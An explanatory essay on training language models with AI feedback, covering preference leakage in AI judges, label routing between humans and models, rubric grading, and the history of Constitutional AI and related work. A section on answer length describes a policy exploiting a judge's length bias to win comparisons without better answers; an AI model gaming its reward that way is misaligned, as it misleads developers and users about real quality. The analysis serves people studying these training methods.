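*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models trained on the judges' own writing, since such models can inherit the judges' style. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The same three models then acted as judges and compared these "students".

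Their leakage score measures how much a student's win rate rises above its average when the related model is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so its score is 20%. By the same calculation, Gemini's student also scores 20%. The pair's score is the average of the two, which is again 20%.

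| Relationship or training method, GPT-4o and Gemini students | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| An older relative of the writer is the judge | 2.8% |
| The judge labelled pairs for DPO instead of writing answers | 5.2% |

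The effect was close to zero between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it isn't universal. The score also isn't checked against an independent standard of quality, so it can't show which judge was right about a given answer.

Much of the preference seems to come from style. The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut one measure of the error from 17.8 to 7.3.

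In the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the answers that the best models imitated and also judged those models. Sharma and colleagues expected this to favour training on GPT-4's labels, because the labelling and the test used the same prompt. But Li and colleagues found much more leakage when a student model imitated the judge's answers than when it learned from the judge's labels. Some of the advantage that Sharma and colleagues found for imitation may therefore come from GPT-4's bias towards its own style, and human evaluation would have shown how much.

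### How a taste for length spreads

A judge's mild preference can become a strong tendency in a policy, as with answer length. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fits those labels best when it scores the longer answer about 0.41 higher.

The policy then trains to earn that reward. In the ideal solution behind DPO, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β at 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, the long answer gains on the short one by a factor of

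e^(0.405/0.1) ≈ 58

A policy that began by writing each version half the time would end up writing the long one about 98% of the time. Real training usually stops before that point, but it moves the policy toward the long version on every prompt where the judge has the same preference.

Soft labels don't prevent this. A label of 0.6 records the judge's taste accurately, and the taste is the problem.

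If the same judge then compares the new policy with the old one, the new policy wins about 55% of the time because it writes the long version more often, even though its answers are no better. A developer would probably report that as progress, but an evaluator unaffected by length would put the figure at 50%. Using a different judge model helps only if it doesn't share the preference for length, and many models do, as the growth in answer length under self-rewarding suggests.

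Human raters also favor long, detailed answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this preference may partly explain why RLHF improves on examples written by people, who have little incentive to write at length. Google's correction for length was therefore useful even though its evaluators were human.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

Developers can combine human and AI labels. Lambert describes later research in which people label a set of difficult comparisons and a model labels most of the rest. On broad tests that include reasoning, this mixture did better than either source alone.

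Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, of which 2,000 are hard. The AI judge is right on 90% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 84%. If careful human raters get 85% of the hard pairs right, sending them those pairs raises overall accuracy to 89%. At $1 for a human label and one cent for a model's, the labels cost $2,080, compared with $10,000 if humans labeled every pair.

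It is difficult to tell which pairs are hard before paying people to look at them. One obvious clue is the judge's uncertainty, shown by a soft label near 0.5 or a verdict that changes with the order of the answers. But this clue is useful only to the extent that the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely on exam questions before its chat training and much less closely afterwards. If a judge were confidently biased towards long answers, its uncertainty would also flag few of its mistakes for human review.

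The value of human labels also depends on who provides them. People disagree most on hard pairs, so a hurried crowdworker may label those no better than the model does. This may be one reason Google gained nothing when it added human labels to AI labels without selecting the pairs, while the reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved when its developers added human data.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

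By 2026 most developers used different kinds of feedback for different parts of training. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook describes three stages that follow learning to predict text: imitation of example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

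AI labels are now a standard part of preference training. Anthropic states that Claude ranks possible replies during the training of later models. According to Lambert, NVIDIA used both human preference data from Scale AI, a labelling company, and feedback from language models for its Nemotron models. Few published training recipes use a model built specially for judging, because the leading general models judge well.

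Rubrics have extended AI grading to questions with no single checkable answer. OpenAI's staff wrote one rubric for all of GPT-4's refusals. In a newer method that spread from late 2024, a model usually writes a separate rubric for each prompt. One set of instructions for science questions specifies 7 to 20 criteria, weighted 1 to 5 for good points and −1 or −2 for common mistakes.

If a tenant asks how to get a deposit back, a rubric might give 5 points for advising them to request an itemised list of deductions in writing, 3 for explaining small-claims court, and 1 for suggesting wording. An answer that covers the first two earns 8 of the 9 points, while one that only recommends a lawyer earns none. A judge model checks the answer against each criterion, and the policy trains on the total score.

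This method replaces more human work than the methods of 2022 to 2024, in which people wrote the standard and a model applied it. Here a model also writes much of the standard, although people still write the general instructions and the science version starts from a reference answer.

Some feedback now takes the form of a hint rather than a label or a score. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly by having a judge look for common bugs in the model's work. When the judge found one, it inserted a hint at that point. The model then learned to write, without the hint, what it would have written with it.

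Human raters still supply preference data, and the research on routing suggests that their time is best spent on difficult cases. The largest laboratories probably also pay people to write reference answers and test finished models, but Lambert describes their practices as opaque, so the share of labels that still comes from humans is unknown.

Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human labels eventually. Many companies see their human data as a major technical advantage, possibly because it gives them finer control over how a product behaves. Lambert notes that no one has studied whether it gives them that control.

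## Do the dates, citations and people point to independent discovery?

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus and natural selection. They argued that once the necessary parts exist and enough people want the result, somebody will combine them. On that view, Anthropic contributed little to AI labels beyond being early.

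Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, studied 264 multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one researcher, and argued that they are the normal case. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have had several discoverers if the first publication hadn't led the others to move on. A laboratory that was close to Constitutional AI in December 2022 would likewise have had good reason to cite it and build on it, so its next paper would look like a follow-on even if its work had begun independently.

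The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that lists of independent inventions often treat different inventions as one because they share a name. In 1837 Cooke and Wheatstone patented a telegraph whose needles pointed at letters, and Morse showed one that marked a code on paper. Listing both as "the telegraph" counts them as one invention made twice. The name "AI feedback" is just as broad, covering both a model that picks the better of two answers and one that grades a single answer against a rubric.

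### Four tests

This debate suggests four questions to ask about any two groups:

1. Had the later group done its work before the earlier one published? Experiments can come many months before a paper.
2. What had the later group read or heard by then?
3. Did both groups find the same thing, or only things with the same name?
4. Had something that both groups needed just become available? If so, they may have moved at the same time without either copying the other.

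The table shows how four pieces of work compare with Constitutional AI on these tests. The last row compares three methods from early 2024 with one another.

| Work | Gap between publications | Done before the other work appeared? | Had the authors seen it? | Same finding? | What else could explain the timing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | 2.5 months | Very probably | Almost certainly not when they submitted their draft | In part: a prompted model gave the reward, but to game-playing agents | Language models that follow instructions |
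| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 3 months | Unknown | Very probably, by the launch | In part: a prompted model graded single answers, and corrected errors gave preference pairs | GPT-4, available inside OpenAI from August 2022 |
| Lee and colleagues | 8.5 months | No sign of it | Yes | Yes, for labelling pairs | PaLM 2, public from May 2023 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 13 months | No | Yes | In part: the judge also changes during training | DPO and Llama 2, from mid-2023 |
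| Chen, Yuan, Guo and their colleagues | 5 weeks from first to last | Probably, for the main experiments | Too late to shape those experiments | In part: all trained on the policy's latest answers, but chose winners differently | DPO, from May 2023 |

### Dating the experiments

The models used in an experiment give an earliest date for it. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 and used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round. Both models came out in July 2023, seven months after Constitutional AI. The idea could be older than the experiments, but the paper contains little evidence of that. The most similar work it mentions is *Instruction Backtranslation*, an earlier Meta project that Yuan and colleagues call a specialised instance of a self-rewarding model. In that project, a model wrote prompts to fit existing web text and then graded the results to decide which to keep. It also dates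 from the summer of 2023.

Google probably ran its experiments in 2023 as well. The judge and the policies were PaLM 2 models, and Lee and colleagues justify using model labels partly by citing the ChatGPT results that Gilardi and colleagues published in March 2023.

The Stanford and DeepMind researchers who worked on games, by contrast, had to submit a full draft eleven weeks before Constitutional AI appeared. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions and released in 2022, so they had some months to run their experiments before the deadline. Because they used this later model, their results don't show whether the original GPT-3 could have done the same job in 2020.

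GPT-4 is hard to classify because its launch announcement doesn't show whether the rubric grader came before or after Constitutional AI. The announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted the same day, refers to six months of alignment work that drew on lessons from ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so some of that work must date from the three and a half months before GPT-4's launch.

OpenAI describes the grader as related to Sparrow, which appeared on 28 September 2022. If OpenAI got the idea there, it started work between that date and the launch on 14 March 2023, a window of 167 days. Constitutional AI came out on day 78. If every starting date is equally likely, there is a 47% chance that OpenAI started before then. If OpenAI spent the last month on final training and tests, the window shrinks to 137 days and the chance rises to 57%, so a small change in the assumptions changes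 which order is more likely.

The dates are far more informative about early 2024. Chen and colleagues posted their self-play method on 2 January, Yuan and colleagues their self-rewarding models on 18 January, and Guo and colleagues their online feedback on 7 February. The sixteen days between the first two papers were hardly enough for Yuan and colleagues to devise a method, train a 70-billion-parameter model for two rounds and have people judge its answers. The groups must have been working at the same time. DPO had made this kind of experiment much cheaper the previous May, which would explain why the papers appeared so close together.

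All three trained a policy on its own latest answers, but each chose the winning answers in a different way. They count as three discoveries of one idea if we compare the training loops, but as three different ideas if we compare where the judgments came from. The December 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues doesn't add an independent discovery either way, because three of its authors also worked on self-rewarding.

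### What the authors acknowledge

Lee and colleagues clearly present their work as a follow-on to Constitutional AI. They call Constitutional AI the "first effort" to explore RLAIF, and they use Anthropic's name for the method. They also write that Anthropic "did not directly compare the efficacy of human vs. AI feedback", and they make that comparison in their own paper.

But Lee and colleagues give a second source for their work. They say that three papers on getting rewards from language models inspired them to ask whether a model could replace people in collecting preference labels. One is by Kwon and colleagues, and another is a Google paper by Roit and colleagues (2023), who rewarded a summarising model when a second model judged that the article supported the summary. Johan Ferret worked on both this paper and the one by Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues also thank five people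 at Google for developing the training setup behind direct RLAIF. Their account of what inspired them comes from the 2024 conference version, and researchers can come to remember an idea's origins as simpler than they were. Still, it suggests that Google's researchers didn't get the idea of AI labels entirely from Anthropic.

Yuan and colleagues at Meta cite both Anthropic and Google, and define their own contribution as improving the reward model, which both had kept fixed. They write that Constitutional AI trains the policy with a "fixed, separate reward model". They also note that even in RLHF the reward "in a certain sense already comes from a model". Bai and colleagues had made the same point, also using the words "in a certain sense". The phrase is common enough that the match could be chance, but the citations are enough to show that Meta's team knew the earlier paper.

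In the text of its revised system card, OpenAI says its rubric grader is related to two DeepMind projects, by Glaese and Perez. But the numbered references beside the grader's name are to Sparrow and Constitutional AI.

The original *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 very probably cited Constitutional AI too. Its sentence about building content filters with GPT-4 cites reference 100. The same sentence in the revision cites reference 101, which is Constitutional AI. Later references also moved up by one (a dataset of toxic text went from 101 to 102), so the two numbers almost certainly refer to the same paper. The original also lists *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, another Anthropic paper from December 2022 with many of the same authors. OpenAI was therefore reading Anthropic's newest work by the time it wrote the report, but these citations don't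 show what it had read when it built the grader.

OpenAI also had its own precedent for the pairs it made from corrected errors. Saunders and colleagues published OpenAI's work on model-written critiques and revisions six months before Constitutional AI appeared.

Kwon and colleagues make the boldest claim to novelty: "We introduce the idea of using LLMs as a proxy reward function." Neither their paper nor Constitutional AI, by Bai and colleagues, cites the other. The two groups prompted models to act as judges for different purposes, Kwon's to design rewards for game-playing agents and Bai's to supervise chat models. Both borrowed the instruction to think "step by step" from a 2022 paper by Kojima and colleagues, so even groups unaware of each other were using some of the same earlier work.

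Bai and colleagues describe the methods in three earlier papers on critique and feedback as "very similar to our supervised constitutional step", the stage in which a model rewrites its answers. They don't say this of the labelling stage, so they have a stronger claim to priority for AI preference labels than for critique and revision.

### People who changed laboratories

Author lists show how much these groups had in common before any of them used AI labels.

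| Person | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Debate (OpenAI, 2018) | Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022) |
| Dario Amodei | Debate and amplification (OpenAI, 2018) | Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022) |
| Amanda Askell | InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Constitutional AI |
| Ethan Perez | Red teaming with language models (DeepMind, 2022) | Constitutional AI |
| Kyunghyun Cho | Training on written feedback, with Perez (2022) | Self-rewarding models (Meta and New York University, 2024) |

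Irving and Amodei wrote the 2018 debate paper with Paul Christiano, whom Bai and colleagues thank for discussions, so that paper connects directly to both Sparrow and Constitutional AI. Seven of the 51 people who wrote Constitutional AI had also worked on OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Perez had helped write Constitutional AI by the time OpenAI credited him, in March 2023, for earlier related work.

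At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan developed the main ideas in discussion with Yuntao Bai, Askell and Saurav Kadavath. Kadavath had led the July 2022 work on whether models know what they know, which gave the reason to trust a judge's probabilities. The path from one result to the next is short and well documented, and it required nothing from other laboratories that wasn't public.

None of the people in the table took Constitutional AI from Anthropic to a competitor. Constitutional AI also shares none of its 51 authors with the Stanford, Google or Meta paper. People who moved between the laboratories did bring knowledge of how to run RLHF and the belief that AI would have to help supervise AI, but both predate Constitutional AI. People who share that background are likely to try similar things, which makes independent discovery more plausible. The shared background also makes "independent" harder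 to define, because two former colleagues at different companies may each work out the same method alone from a conversation they both remember.

At least one outsider knew of Anthropic's method before Constitutional AI was published on 15 December 2022. Maja Trebacz, who had worked on Sparrow, the most similar existing system, commented on a draft. There is nothing improper about that, and no sign that Trebacz passed it on. But it means the publication date doesn't show when outsiders first learned of the method.

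### Why a missing citation proves little

Researchers cite what they remember, what reviewers ask for and what helps to explain their own contribution. They often learn about an idea from a talk or a colleague, but they rarely cite conversations. For example, one of the Stanford paper's four authors worked at DeepMind, where colleagues were building Sparrow that same summer. The paper doesn't cite Sparrow, and we can't tell from its references whether a colleague mentioned the project.

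A group can also get an idea second-hand. Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr on the UltraFeedback labels, so their work was clearly not independent, even though it would look independent by the citation test alone.

A paper can also cite work that did not influence it. Yuan and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' self-play paper as recent work, although the two projects must have overlapped almost entirely. If Kwon and colleagues had cited Constitutional AI in their final version in February 2023, they would have been acknowledging a new paper as a courtesy, and the citation would not have been evidence that it influenced their September draft.

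A citation shows that the authors knew of a paper by the time they finished writing. Showing that it influenced them takes further evidence, such as a borrowed name, an explicit acknowledgment or a shared dataset. Google's paper has all three. For the dataset, Lee and colleagues trained on comparisons that Anthropic had released. The evidence that the Stanford paper was independent is the submission deadline, not the missing citation.

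### What would secrecy have bought Anthropic?

If Anthropic had not published Constitutional AI, the general idea of training a system on a prompted model's verdicts would still have become public with Kwon and colleagues' paper on 27 February 2023, ten and a half weeks after Anthropic's actual publication. OpenAI's rubric grader would have followed two weeks later, assuming OpenAI didn't need Anthropic's example to build it.

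Neither publication contained all of Constitutional AI. Someone would still have had to prompt a model to compare two chat answers and train a reward model on the results. Google might have reached this combination from the Stanford paper and its own work on summaries, but there is no record of when. Secrecy could therefore have protected the broad idea for at most the ten and a half weeks, though the combination might have stayed private for longer.

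How much longer depends heavily on the number of rivals. Suppose that each rival laboratory, working alone, has a 50% chance of finding the method within a year, and that this chance is spread evenly over time. The probability that none of *n* rivals has found it after *t* months is

P(none) = 0.5^(n × t / 12)

The chance that the idea is still secret falls to half after 12 months with one rival, and after 4 months with three. Anthropic had at least three rivals with strong models and working RLHF in 2022: OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's other research groups. The 50% is only an assumption, but whatever the figure, a secret doesn't last long when several able groups are looking, even if each is fairly slow.

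Rivals might also have kept the method secret. The laboratories would then have lost little time, but everyone else would have lost a good deal waiting for somebody to publish, including groups such as Dubois's and Cui's and the people who used their data and code.

A competitor might not have thought of some particular techniques, such as Anthropic's clamping of its judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Google, Meta and OpenAI don't report doing this, but they may not have needed to. Google averaged its judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers, and Meta's loop kept only a winner and a loser, which left no probabilities to clamp. Anthropic could probably have kept this detail secret for years, but it would have gained very little. A rival without it might have wasted some training runs on policies that wrote extreme replies, then found another remedy.

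Secrecy would also have defeated part of the purpose, because Bai and colleagues wanted the principles that govern a model to be easier to see and thought that a wider group of people should eventually rewrite them. They did recognise that a method that makes it easier to train a model to behave as its creators intend also helps creators with bad intentions. But holding the paper back for a few months would have slowed such people by that long at most, unless the rest of the field had held back too.

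Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the way it launched the model would affect competition between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months, or announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3, would reduce the risk of a race. OpenAI added that quiet launches can have limited effect when people can easily try a new capability. A training method is less visible than a chatbot, so it should be easier to keep secret. But OpenAI lists tacit knowledge passing between scientists among the things that speed up AI development, and scientists had been moving between these laboratories for years.

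The publication gaps of 3, 8.5 and 13 months don't measure how long secrecy would have delayed the later groups, unless those groups were working without knowledge of the earlier paper. For a follow-on, the gap shows how long it took to build on a published idea. Without the earlier paper, Google's team might have started that spring, prompted by the Stanford paper, or two years later, and the published gap would be 8.5 months in either case. At least seven of Meta's 13 months passed before its starting model was available outside the company, so that gap reflects the release of Llama 2 as much as the spread of AI labels. Only OpenAI's gap could set an upper limit on the delay. If its grader was independent, Anthropic led OpenAI by at most three months and may not have led at all.
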